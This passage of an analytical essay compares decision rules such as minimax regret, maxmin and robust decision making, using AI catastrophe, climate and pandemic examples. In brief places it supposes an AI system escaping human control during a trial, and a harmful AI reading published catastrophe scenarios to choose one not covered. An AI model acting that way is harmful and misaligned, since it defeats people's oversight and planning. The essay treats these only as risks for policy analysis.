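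The gap is called **regret**. If *L*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*) is the expected loss from option *a* under hazard model *m*, the regret is

*R*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*) = *L*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*) − min<sub>*b*</sub> *L*<sub>*m*</sub>(*b*),

where the last term is the smallest loss that any option gives under that model. **Minimax regret** is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest:

min<sub>*a*</sub> max<sub>*m*</sub> *R*<sub>*m*</sub>(*a*).

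As with maxmin, the government does not have to say how likely each model is. Under High, large spending gives the smallest loss, 6.50 years of consumption. Doing nothing gives 12.00, so its regret is 5.50. The full set of regrets, in years of present consumption, is:

| | Low | Middle | High | Backfire | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.14 | 5.50 | 0 | 5.50 |
| Moderate | 0.08 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.58 | 3.20 |
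| Large | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 | 1.70 | **1.70** |

Large spending is therefore the best choice under minimax regret, the opposite of the result under maxmin. It would remain the best choice unless it raised the probability of catastrophe under Backfire by more than 2.25 percentage points, instead of the assumed 1 point. The result is more sensitive to how well spending works. If, in the first three models, spending reduces the danger only as much as on Jones's baseline curve, the largest regrets are 1.26 for no spending, 0.96 for moderate spending and 1.70 for large spending, so moderate spending is best.

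### Losses that no option avoids

The two rules disagree because the government loses at least 12 years under Backfire whatever it does. Maxmin compares total losses, so it ranks the options by their losses under Backfire, the worst case, although they differ by only 1.70 years there. Regret excludes the 12 years that no choice could have saved, so under Backfire it counts only the harm done by spending. That harm is smaller than the harm done by doing nothing under High.

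The difference is clearer in a more extreme case, where the advisers replace Backfire with a model in which the probability of catastrophe is 50 percent and no amount of spending can change it. The losses under this model are 60.00 years for nothing, 60.10 for moderate spending and 60.50 for large spending. A maxmin government would spend nothing, which saves a tenth of a year compared with moderate spending under this model but gives up the chance to save five and a half years if High is right. The model has little effect on the choice under minimax regret, because the largest regret it can cause is half a year.

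Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, consider this the main reason to prefer regret to total cost. They also compared the two rules on randomly generated problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios. Choosing by regret gave an average cost about 4 percent lower than choosing by total cost. The advantage is small, and real hazard models are not randomly generated, but the result suggests that the hopeless case matters beyond contrived examples.

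The economist Charles Manski has long defended the rule. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) argues that it balances two kinds of error. For example, a doctor can watch a patient who needed treatment, or treat one who would have been better off without it. If a health planner can treat some patients and watch the rest, minimax regret recommends a mixture. The share to treat is the largest regret from watching everyone, divided by the sum of that regret and the largest regret from treating everyone. If these regrets are 3 and 1, the planner treats three quarters of the patients, and the regret from either error is at most 0.75.

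Humanity can't divide itself in this way, because extinction would kill everyone. But a government can choose an intermediate budget. If results change linearly between budgets of 1 and 5 percent of consumption, each extra percentage point lowers the regret under High by 0.80 years and raises the regret under Backfire by 0.28. The two regrets are equal at about 3.4 percent, where the largest regret is 1.26 years instead of 1.70.

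According to Manski, when no option is at least as good as the others under every model, we can show that a choice is reasonable but not that it is optimal.

### Cutting emissions under 100 climate models

The largest recent test of the rule comes from climate policy. Rennels and colleagues worked out the best path of emissions cuts under each of their 100 model structures, which gave them 100 candidate policies. They then calculated how each would perform under every structure and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

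The winning policy brings net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80 percent of the candidate policies reach zero later. Under the winning policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the structures and never exceeds 2.6°C, whereas some combinations of policy and structure reach 5°C. A policy designed to give the best average result, weighting every structure equally, reaches zero nearly thirty years later than the winning policy.

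Minimax regret favors fast emissions cuts because emitting too much carbon causes much more regret than emitting too little. Exceeding the best level of emissions by about 500 billion tons of carbon caused, on average, about four times as much regret as falling short of it by the same amount. The largest regret from emitting too much was about fifteen times the largest from emitting too little.

Most of this imbalance comes from the models in which warming slows economic growth, an assumption Rennels and colleagues took from a 2015 study by Marshall Burke and others. Assumptions about population, growth and emissions also matter. A policy designed for a future in which emissions stay low without much intervention does very badly if they don't.

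The study used five accounts of the damage from warming but only one basic formula for the cost of cutting emissions, with uncertain parameters and two possible dates for large-scale carbon removal. Rennels and colleagues say that few suitable cost models were available. Its list of models therefore includes several ways for a weak policy to end in disaster and fewer ways for a strict one to turn out badly. A list of AI hazard models that included High and left out Backfire would have the same slant.

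The thirty-year gap is also puzzling. Rennels and colleagues also tried choosing the policy with the smallest average regret, and again found that emissions should reach zero by 2050. But average regret and average loss always rank policies in the same order, because the amount subtracted from a policy's loss under each model is the same for every policy. The policy with the best average result should therefore also have the smallest average regret, yet that policy reaches zero emissions nearly thirty years after 2050.

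The likely explanation is that this policy was not one of the 100 candidates, each the best for a single structure. If so, restricting the choice to those candidates was enough to bring the date forward by decades under the average-regret rule. The restriction may also explain part of the gap under minimax regret. The imbalance between the two mistakes is a more reliable finding than the number of years.

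An earlier study, *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022), applied the rule to a disagreement about values. Economists disagree about the discount rate, the percentage by which a planner marks down costs and benefits for each year until they occur. The study combined six climate models with seven discount rates from 1 to 7 percent, then compared the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, along with a policy of doing nothing. Minimax regret favored a discount rate of 2 percent, and the policy it selected kept warming below 2°C under most of the study's assumptions about costs and damages.

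Treating values as another kind of uncertainty favors whoever values the future most, though it seems attractive for AI because people disagree about how much future generations should count. If the government counts one future generation, the loss from a catastrophe rises from 120 years of consumption to 360, and the regret from doing nothing under High rises from 5.5 years to 17.5. If the government included both values in its analysis, the larger one would determine its largest regrets, however few citizens held that view.

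### Dividing computing power before anyone knows what works

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to how an AI company divides its computing power during 18 months of very fast progress. The company starts with 50 percent in research that makes its models more capable, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent in serving customers. A regulator wants more safety research but limits how much service customers lose, and no stage of progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

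The regulator has to fix the three shares before learning how safety research works. Gan considers 13 possibilities, called "technologies", which differ in several ways, including how productive the research is, whether its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether it also makes models more capable. Regret is the probability of catastrophe under the chosen shares minus the probability under the best fixed shares for a regulator who knew the right technology. Catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

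In the main case, customers can use all the computing power that becomes free when the 18 months end. With the smallest of three limits on lost service, the regulator should leave 50 percent in capability research and raise safety research to 14.5 percent, at the customers' expense. Some of the results are:

| How safety research works | Catastrophe, original shares | Catastrophe, chosen shares | Regret, in points |
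|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.00% | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.92% | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Baseline, but the danger continues afterwards | 99.98% | 99.25% | 0.00 |
| Baseline, but it also advances capability | 75.00% | 58.68% | 5.44 |

The scenario's 75 percent is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how AI might develop. Gan describes the results as consequences of such judgments, not as estimates of the danger. When the effect of safety research is known, starting from 25 percent instead changes the level of risk but not who should give up computing power.

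Across all the limits and assumptions about customers that Gan tried, the regret was at most 0.28 percentage points in the ten technologies where safety research does not advance capability. Uncertainty about how productive the research is therefore matters little, because much the same shares are best either way. Regret was larger in the other three technologies, where safety research also advances capability, reaching 5.90 points in the main case. Moving computing power into safety research then causes less delay and harms customers less, so a regulator who knew about this side effect could have chosen a larger share. Finding out whether the side effect exists would remove that regret, but finding out whether safety research is unproductive would not change it.

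A choice can have low regret and still carry a high risk. In the third row of the table, catastrophe is almost certain, yet the regret is zero because no other fixed shares would have done better. The scale also matters when the danger is this high, because a rise from 98 to 99 percent counts as only one point of regret even though it halves the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Gan notes that a different measure of danger could change the ranking in such cases.

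The chosen shares reduce the danger under all 13 technologies, so none of those technologies resembles Backfire. The small regrets are reassuring given our uncertainty about how well safety research works, but they don't account for the possibility that it does harm.

### How an unwanted option can change the choice

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the government will not choose can change which of the other options it does choose. Many theorists consider this a serious fault. Manski's *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) discusses this objection, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954.

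This can happen in the invented case. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth option, Acceleration, which removes rules that slow AI development. It costs nothing and makes no difference under Low or Middle. Under High, it raises the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 12 percent. Under Backfire, where the danger comes from moving too slowly through a risky period, it lowers the probability to 8 percent, or to 5 percent if its supporters are more optimistic. The largest regrets become:

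| | Without Acceleration | Acceleration lowers Backfire to 8% | Acceleration lowers Backfire to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.50 | 5.50 | **6.00** |
| Moderate | 3.20 | **3.20** | 6.58 |
| Large | **1.70** | 4.10 | 7.70 |
| Acceleration | | 7.90 | 7.90 |

Acceleration ranks last each time, but including it changes the choice from large to moderate spending, and then to no spending. It gives the government a better way to deal with Backfire, so the regret of every other option is higher in that scenario.

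Maxmin avoids this problem because adding or removing options never changes how it ranks the rest (*Choice Structures in Games*, 2023). Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz made a similar requirement one of their axioms for choice under ignorance, and *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) counts the violation as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret. Minimax regret can also produce circular preferences. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three options in which a planner who compares two at a time would prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

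The practical danger is that people can manipulate minimax regret. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best one under some scenario, someone can make it win by adding another option with suitable costs. All three original options in the invented case meet this condition. The operator of Britain's electricity grid has used minimax regret to decide which projects to build. When companies propose the projects, they may gain from proposing one that they don't expect anybody to accept. An AI company that opposed safety spending would have the same reason to propose Acceleration.

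Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Chernoff's objection is not a sound reason to dismiss the rule. His reply has some merit. If minimax regret recommends a single option, no other option can be at least as good under every model and better under one. Adding an option also can't change the choice among the others if, under each model, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Acceleration affects the choice only because it would do better than any other option if Backfire were right, which is useful information.

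The reply is convincing when a government has honestly listed everything it could do. It is weaker when interested parties write the list, because the government then has to check the claimed effects of options it does not intend to choose. The difference between 8 and 5 percent in the table might be just an optimistic guess.

One remedy is to compare each option's result under each model with the median result instead of the best. Anderson and Zachary suggest that this would be harder to manipulate, since one extreme option has little effect on a median. In the original case with three options, moderate spending comes out best by this measure, but largely because it produces the median result under three of the four models, which is little reason to choose it.

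### How two scenarios can decide everything

Minimax regret can also depend on very few of the models. In 2015 Britain's National Grid used it to recommend how much generating capacity the country should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Too little capacity would risk power cuts, and too much would waste money. National Grid considered 19 scenarios, and the result was 47.8 gigawatts.

Anderson and Zachary found that the two most extreme scenarios alone gave the same answer as all 19 together. The other 17 could have changed without affecting it, as long as none became more extreme than those two. Anderson and Zachary also prove that at most two scenarios determine the answer when a planner is choosing one quantity, such as a capacity or a budget, and regret rises steadily on either side of the best amount. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel expressed concern about how extreme the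 deciding scenarios were.

The compromise budget of 3.4 percent in the invented case is another example, because it depends only on High and Backfire. If the government removed High from its list, doing nothing would be best, with a largest regret of 0.14 years. High therefore affects the choice here as much as Backfire does under maxmin, however unlikely the advisers think High is.

In minimax regret, the list of models takes over much of the role that probabilities play in an expected-value calculation. Manski accepts that the list is subjective but says that it should be credible, based on reasonable theory and the available data, which rules out wild stories. But deciding whether a model is credible enough to include is already a rough judgment about its probability, and the model then counts either fully or not at all. The method also doesn't help with unawareness since, as Manski acknowledges,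 decision theory leaves out possibilities nobody has listed.

Minimizing average regret would make the answer depend on every model. In the invented case, the average regrets are about 1.4 years for spending nothing, 1.0 for moderate spending and 0.5 for large spending. Adding Acceleration would raise all three averages by the same amount, so their order would not change. But minimizing average regret is the same as using expected value with equal weights, and it has the same weakness: splitting or combining models changes the weights. This is hard to avoid, because Anderson and Zachary prove that any rule that combines regrets smoothly and ignores irrelevant options must be equivalent to minimizing expected loss for some set of probabilities.

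Anderson and Zachary prefer a compromise that doesn't require planners to give every scenario a probability. Planners name some core scenarios and agree that certain extreme ones are less likely. They then consider every set of probabilities that fits this agreement and choose the option whose worst average regret is smallest.

Suppose the government's advisers agree only that High and Backfire are each at most a tenth as likely as Middle. The worst average regret is then 0.63 years for spending nothing, 0.32 for moderate spending and 0.44 for large spending, so this one rough statement about likelihood is enough to change the best choice from large spending to moderate. Specialists might accept such a statement more readily than a precise probability, but for AI it would still be controversial, since a quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the risk of extinction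 at 12 percent or more.

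## Robust plans, and learning before committing

Maxmin and minimax regret are both rules for choosing from a fixed list of options. In the invented case, each of the three options does badly under some hazard model. A government could pick the least bad option or look for a better plan.

**Robust decision making** is a procedure for finding a robust plan. Researchers at RAND developed it around 2000, following arguments there about what military simulations were good for if nobody trusted their predictions. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that relying on predictions under deep uncertainty can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions. The procedure instead uses computer models to find out what would make a plan fail.

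### Testing a plan until it fails

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe how a water agency in Southern California used the procedure. The agency had written a 25-year plan in 2005 without considering climate change. Two years later, RAND helped it test the plan:

1. **Propose a plan and define failure.** The agency intended to use much more groundwater and recycled water. It counted the plan as a failure if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above its best estimate.
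2. **Run the plan over many futures.** A computer model tried 200 combinations of assumptions about the climate, the economy and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The plan failed in about 120 of them.
3. **Find the conditions in which it fails.** High costs came from three things happening together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, less of the rain soaked into underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.
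4. **Revise the plan and test it again.** The agency compared several additions, such as storing more water in wet years.
5. **Set signposts.** Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take action if the gap had passed a set size.

The signposts cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30 with the same early investments as the original plan. The agency also chose to expand recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped the agency build support for this plan even among customers who doubted climate change.

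A government could treat AI precautions the same way, but the second step would be harder. The water model rests on well-understood facts about rain, rivers and pipes, while no comparable model connects safety spending to the probability of a catastrophe. The four hazard models are little more than guesses about that relationship.

### Carbon taxes and subsidies in 1,611 futures

An early climate study comes closer to the AI problem because its model included technological change and human behavior. In *Carrots and Sticks for New Technology* (2000), Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should subsidize low-emission technologies as well as tax carbon. New technologies often get cheaper as more people use them, and buyers learn from one another whether they work, so a good technology may spread too slowly if everyone waits for somebody else to go first. In simple economic theory,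 which leaves out these effects, a tax is enough.

Robalino and Lempert simulated an economy of many producers who choose between high-, medium- and low-emission energy. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. They used a search program to look for combinations of input values that were as different as possible but still reproduced the economic history of the previous 50 years. It found 1,611 combinations, and the emissions they projected for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

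The policies also had their own signposts. The carbon tax would rise each year but return to its starting level in a recession. The subsidy would end once the technology reached a certain market share, or if it had not reached a lower share after a set number of years.

Taxes, with or without subsidies, consistently did better than subsidies alone or no policy. Combining taxes and subsidies led to lower regret than taxes alone except when climate damage was small or buyers had little to learn from one another. In those cases the combination was only slightly worse, whereas taxes alone did much worse in the futures that favored the combination. Robalino and Lempert then used a computer search to look for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

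Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still uses the study to demonstrate the method. According to the study, anyone who thinks that serious climate damage and market failures that hold back new technologies are both at least moderately likely should prefer the combination. People can agree with that without agreeing on either probability. The failed search for counterexamples is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the computer could search only the futures that the model could produce.

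### Good enough in most futures

A robust plan does reasonably well in many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Choosing a plan this way is a form of **satisficing**, the economist Herbert Simon's term for searching until one finds an option that is good enough. In robust decision making, the planner already has a set of options and prefers the one that is good enough in the widest range of futures.

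*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) offers a qualified defense of this rule for long-term policy. A policy that is best under someone's best guess at the probabilities may be terrible under others that fit the evidence equally well. Maxmin guards against this but evaluates policies using only the most pessimistic probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad want a rule that also takes moderate probabilities into account.

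An older rule, the domain criterion, favors the option that is best, rather than good enough, under the most probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two rules to elections in which each distribution is a voter. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies, and 40 percent prefer taxes alone. If voters can name only their favorite, as under the domain criterion, the mix wins. But if someone divides it into versions with generous and modest subsidies, each may get 30 percent, and taxes alone will win with 40. Under the "good enough" rule, voters can approve of every option they find acceptable, so dividing the mix does no harm because most supporters of one version will approve of the other too.

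This argument works only if "acceptable" has a fixed meaning. RAND's researchers usually define it by regret, so a plan is acceptable if it comes close enough to the best available option. Adding an option can then make an acceptable plan unacceptable. Minimax regret has the same fault, which is why adding Acceleration changed the government's choice. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute limit, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even if no available option would have prevented it.

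In the invented case, however, the answer depends heavily on the limit. If a government accepts expected losses of up to 8 years of consumption, large spending is acceptable under Low, Middle and High, while the other two options are acceptable only under Low and Middle. If it accepts losses of up to 12.1 years, doing nothing is acceptable under all four models, but both kinds of spending fail under Backfire. A limit on regret at least ignores losses that no option can avoid. If the government requires an option to come within 1.5 years of the best option under each model, each of the three fails under exactly one model.

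Mogensen and Thorstad acknowledge two larger gaps in the case for satisficing. Nobody can check its record on long-term decisions, because the results are still decades or centuries away. And even if approval voting is better than voting for a single favorite, another voting system, perhaps one that needs no threshold, could be better still.

### Probabilities by the back door

Robust decision making is supposed to work without agreed probabilities, but it faces the same objection as minimax regret, that choosing which futures to test is already a judgment about their probability. The objection is strongest when planners count the futures in which a plan succeeds. Let *s*<sub>*j*</sub> be 1 if the plan is good enough in future *j* and 0 if it is not. With *n* futures, the share in which it succeeds is

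(1/*n*)*s*<sub>1</sub> + (1/*n*)*s*<sub>2</sub> + … + (1/*n*)*s*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds amounts to calculating an expected value with a probability of 1/*n* for each future, so it has the same weakness as equal weights: the ranking depends on how the models are divided. In the invented case, each of the three options succeeds under three of the four models, meaning that it comes within 1.5 years of the best option. If the advisers split High into one model with a 9 percent danger and another with 11 percent, large spending succeeds under four of the five models and the other options under three. If they split Backfire instead, large spending comes last.

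Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a reply for planners who test a policy against many probability distributions instead of many futures. If the evidence is too weak to support a single distribution, no distribution in the set is the "true" one, and planners should keep the whole set. Measuring how much of the set favors a policy is then different from stating how likely the policy is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure whether this will persuade people. The reply also does not help planners who count futures, because exactly one future will happen.

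A better way to limit the problem may be to look for a plan that is good enough in every future on the list. The planner then doesn't have to count or weight the futures, and splitting one into several similar ones cannot hurt the plan. The planner still has to decide what goes on the list, but calling a future worth checking is a weaker claim than giving it a probability. Some plans will fail in at least one future on any reasonable list, and people then have to discuss how likely those failures are, but that is a narrower question. The water agency had to consider only one combination of three conditions, not the whole climate forecast.

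### Disasters for underwriters to price

No test can include a future that nobody has thought of. To address this, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The underwriters would not have to sell any insurance. The proposal is modeled on the terrorism program's request that insurers estimate their losses from an invented attack. One request specified a street corner in Atlanta, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind.

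Suppose the writers describe an AI-caused failure of the power grid. The underwriters estimate its frequency, λ, at once in 1,000 years and its average cost, ξ, at $500 billion. The expected loss is λξ, or $500 million a year. An analyst without such a team might still have thought of this event, with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the yearly loss by

(1 − π)λξ,

which is $400 million if π is 20 percent. The organizers add each priced scenario to the total, publish it and commission another, for as long as the next one seems likely to be worth its cost.

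Carpenter and colleagues separate the people who write a disaster scenario from the underwriters who judge its probability, because a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. People who have spent weeks inventing a disaster may be poor judges of its probability, and underwriters who had no part in writing it can be more skeptical. But the detail is also useful because it can show where somebody could have intervened. For example, if the attacker in a scenario needs access to a laboratory, one possible intervention is to control access to laboratories.

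The formula for the gain assumes much of its own conclusion, because it treats the underwriters' estimates as correct on average when no real event exists to check them against. If the underwriters exaggerate a danger, the analyst who never thought of it may be closer to the truth. Scenario writers may also favor events that are dramatic or similar to those they already know. Carpenter and colleagues add a problem specific to AI: a system with harmful aims could read the published scenarios and choose something not in them. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though fewer people could then learn from them.

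A government with four hazard models could use the exercise to add a fifth or a sixth, but it would still need a plan it can change when something unexpected happens.

### When waiting helps and when it hurts

Changing a plan is useful only if people learn something in time and have not already done what they would want to undo. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives **option value**. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why it matters for irreversible decisions such as developing a wilderness. Christian Gollier and Nicolas Treich's 2003 article on the economics of the precautionary principle is part of the same line of work on how the prospect of learning more should affect what people do now.

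Suppose a new technology is safe with a probability of 70 percent. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 10 a year for ten years. If it is dangerous, using it causes a permanent loss of 150. The expected results are:

| | Calculation | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Use it fully now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 | 25 |
| Wait a year, and learn whether it is safe | 0.7 × 90 | 63 |
| Wait a year, and learn nothing | 0.7 × 90 − 0.3 × 150 | 18 |
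| Try it at a tenth of the scale for a year, and learn | 0.7 × 91 − 0.3 × 15 | 59 |

Waiting is very valuable if time alone reveals the danger, and wasteful if it does not. If people can learn only by using the technology, a small trial is the best choice. The last row assumes that a small trial does little harm. That is reasonable for a faulty medical chatbot, but not for a system that might escape human control, because it could do all the damage during the trial.

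Much of the disagreement between economic models of AI comes from whether they assume people learn by waiting or by doing. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) place Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's 2024 model in the first group. Learning by waiting favors slower adoption, particularly if a disaster would do great damage, although Carpenter and colleagues point out that the regulator in the model must know the size of the damage in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo place Joshua Gans's 2025 model in the second group, where early use has the extra benefit of revealing problems.

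Koh and Sanguanmoo's own model allows both. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives the reason for this assumption, that people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. The regulator may know less than the company, which may also care less about harm to others. If *l*<sub>*t*</sub> is the scale in period *t* and μ<sub>*t*</sub> the current belief about whether the technology is safe, society wants the path that maximizes the expected value of

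Σ<sub>*t*</sub> β<sup>*t*−1</sup> *V*(μ<sub>*t*</sub>, *l*<sub>*t*</sub>), with *l*<sub>*t*</sub> never falling,

where *V* is the benefit to society and β discounts later periods. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can do no better in the worst case than to work out this path from its own information and forbid the company to go any faster. They call the rule an adaptive speed limit, because the cap moves as the regulator learns. A company that wants to go too fast runs into the cap. A company that stays below it probably has private reasons for caution, and since it cares less than society about the harm, anything that worries the company should worry everyone else.

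The speed limit has the practical advantage that the regulator will still want to enforce it later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, when there are finitely many possible scales, no other rule with the same worst-case guarantee has this advantage. But the guarantee covers only uncertainty about what the company knows and wants. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous to calculate the cap, so the rule does not settle a dispute between Low and High.

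### When going faster is safer

All these models assume that remaining at the present level of technology is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) reject this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because some dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, already exist. In a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they distinguish state risk, the danger of remaining at that level, from transition risk, the danger of the experiments that lead to the next one.

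Faster progress reduces state risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If the danger is 0.1 percent a year and it takes 50 years to develop a remedy, the total is about 5 percent. At twice the speed it is about 2.5 percent. Transition risk stays the same if acceleration only brings the same experiments forward, but it increases if people take more risks when they hurry. For small probabilities, a simple version of the total danger at speed *g* is

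*S*/*g* + *Tg*,

where *S* and *T* are the state and transition risks at the present speed of 1. If *S* is 4 percent and *T* is 1 percent, the total is 5 percent at the present speed, 4 percent at twice that speed and 5 percent again at four times. The safest speed is √(*S*/*T*), which is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also expect richer societies to spend more on safety, so growth can bring forward a time when the danger is low. They conclude that the safest rate of technological growth may easily be high.

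This is the best argument for taking Backfire seriously, but it applies to some precautions more than others. In the 2024 version of the paper, the argument concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors alike. A pause in AI development that left vaccine research at full speed would be a different kind of change, and safety research that delays nothing is not a slowdown at all. In the 2024 version, acceleration can also raise the total danger if policy fails badly enough or if speed itself creates danger. People who want to slow AI down believe these conditions hold.

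### A plan that learns first

The government in the invented case could use these ideas to design a fourth option, **Learn first**. Under this option, the government gives up 1 percent of consumption a year for two years and learns only whether Backfire is true. It then stops spending if Backfire is true, and otherwise gives up 5 percent a year for the remaining eight years. Because the large program starts late, it removes 40 percent of the danger instead of half.

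Under High, the first two years cost 0.02 years of consumption and the next eight cost 0.40. The probability of catastrophe falls from 10 to 6 percent, and 6 percent of 120 is 7.20, so the total is 7.62. The results under all four models, in years of present consumption, are:

| | Low | Middle | High | Backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.49 | 1.14 | 7.62 | 12.02 |
| Regret | 0.37 | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.02 |

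Learn first has a largest regret of 1.12 years, compared with 1.70 for large spending, although it is not the best option under any model. It is the only one of the four options within 1.5 years of the best under every model. It also has the lowest expected loss if the four models are equally likely, at 5.32 years against 5.47 for large spending. If High and Backfire each have a weight of only 1 percent and the rest is split evenly between Low and Middle, moderate spending is better than Learn first by about two months of consumption. Doing nothing is still the best option under maxmin, because the two years of learning cost 0.02 years of consumption and cannot help if Backfire is true.

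The next step in robust decision making is to look for the conditions in which this plan fails. If the danger under High is above about 13 percent, the delay does too much harm for the plan to come within 1.5 years of the best option. Some experts' estimates are about that high, so this is a real possibility. The plan also fails if starting late means it removes less than about 37 percent of the danger.

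The plan is even more sensitive to how much the government can learn. A government that wrongly concluded that Backfire was true would spend nothing under High and lose 12.02 years instead of 7.62. If the evidence pointed the wrong way more than about 9 percent of the time, Learn first would fail the test, and above about 13 percent it would have a larger maximum regret than large spending. This accuracy would be hard to achieve because the government would have only indirect evidence of whether precautions raise the probability of extinction, such as whether strict rules drive AI development toward less careful companies. The example also assumes that no catastrophe can happen during the two years and that spending 1 percent over that period does no harm, even under Backfire.

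Neither money spent on precautions nor a missed chance to prevent a catastrophe can be recovered. To see which matters more, suppose the government spends 5 percent from the start and stops after two years if it finds that Backfire is true. If the harm under Backfire builds up evenly over the decade, two years of large spending raise the probability of catastrophe from 10 percent to only 10.2 percent. The loss is then 12.34 years, a regret of 0.34 years. Under High there is no regret, because the spending started on time. The plan's largest regret is 0.44 years, under Low, which is much less than the 1.12 years for Learn first.

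A slow start is therefore preferable only if the early harm from large spending is severe and permanent. In this example, at least 85 percent of the harm would have to occur in the first two years. That could happen if strict rules immediately and permanently drove the most careful developers out of the field. It is much less likely with research grants, which a government can cancel. The government might also have practical reasons to start slowly. There may be too few trained researchers to spend 5 percent of consumption well in the first year, and large programs are hard to close once people depend on them.

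In either version, the government needs to set a signpost in advance. Companies that would profit from weaker rules have a reason to claim that precautions are backfiring, and people whose jobs depend on the program have a reason to deny it. If the government waits until the two years are over to decide what counts as evidence, it will have to choose between their competing claims.

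## What pandemic preparedness shows about paying in advance

Health officials often have to pay for protection against a disease before they know whether it will spread. If the chance of a pandemic is 20 percent, a sensible precaution will look unnecessary in hindsight four times out of five, so the outcome alone is a poor basis for judging their decision.

### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, a training camp in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that normally infects pigs. One died, about a dozen fell ill and as many as 500 may have been infected. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

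The US health secretary later asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out how the government had responded. *The Swine Flu Affair*, their account, reports that most of the experts who met on March 10 privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 percent but did not discuss these numbers with each other. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo that called a pandemic a "strong possibility" and recommended vaccinating the whole population. President Ford agreed, and Congress provided $135 million.

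Vaccinations began on October 1. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, but swine flu had not returned. Doctors had also found more cases than expected of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal. Officials suspended the program on December 16 and never resumed mass vaccination. Later estimates put the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or a little over 400 cases.

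Sencer lost his job, but thirty years later he and a colleague defended the program in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). They argue that when lives are at stake, overreacting is better than doing too little, and they put the direct cost at less than $500 million in 2006 prices. If the chance of a pandemic was only 2 percent, spending $500 million was justified as long as the vaccine would have prevented $25 billion of harm in a pandemic, or about 3,600 deaths at $7 million a life. The 1918 flu killed some 450,000 Americans. Antibiotics would have lowered the toll in 1976, but making the vaccine was probably still a good bet.

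Giving people the vaccine was a separate decision, and Neustadt and Fineberg criticize officials for never treating it as one. Russell Alexander, a member of the expert committee, asked what evidence would lead them to store the vaccine instead. Nobody answered him. Sencer's staff did have a reason not to wait, since the vaccine takes two weeks to work and air travel could spread flu across the country sooner than that. But some of the program's critics later said they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months of a new outbreak.

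By October, more than seven months had passed without another outbreak, so a pandemic was less likely than it had seemed in March. Alexander had warned against injecting 200 million people without a clear need, though nobody could have predicted Guillain-Barré syndrome. Officials could have announced in March that vaccinations would start only if the virus appeared somewhere else. Ford had instead promised vaccine for everyone, and he had no agreed reason to change course while his advisers still told him a pandemic was possible.

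### Flu drugs and vaccines around 2009

Governments stockpiled antiviral drugs for the next pandemic, mainly because of a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. Britain spent about £424 million on one of them, Tamiflu, between 2006 and 2013.

The pandemic that arrived in 2009 came from a different virus and was much milder than people had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine for a population of about 65 million. In January 2010, when only about 5 million people had been vaccinated, the government canceled its order for 50 million of those doses. Critics across Europe accused health authorities of exaggerating the danger.

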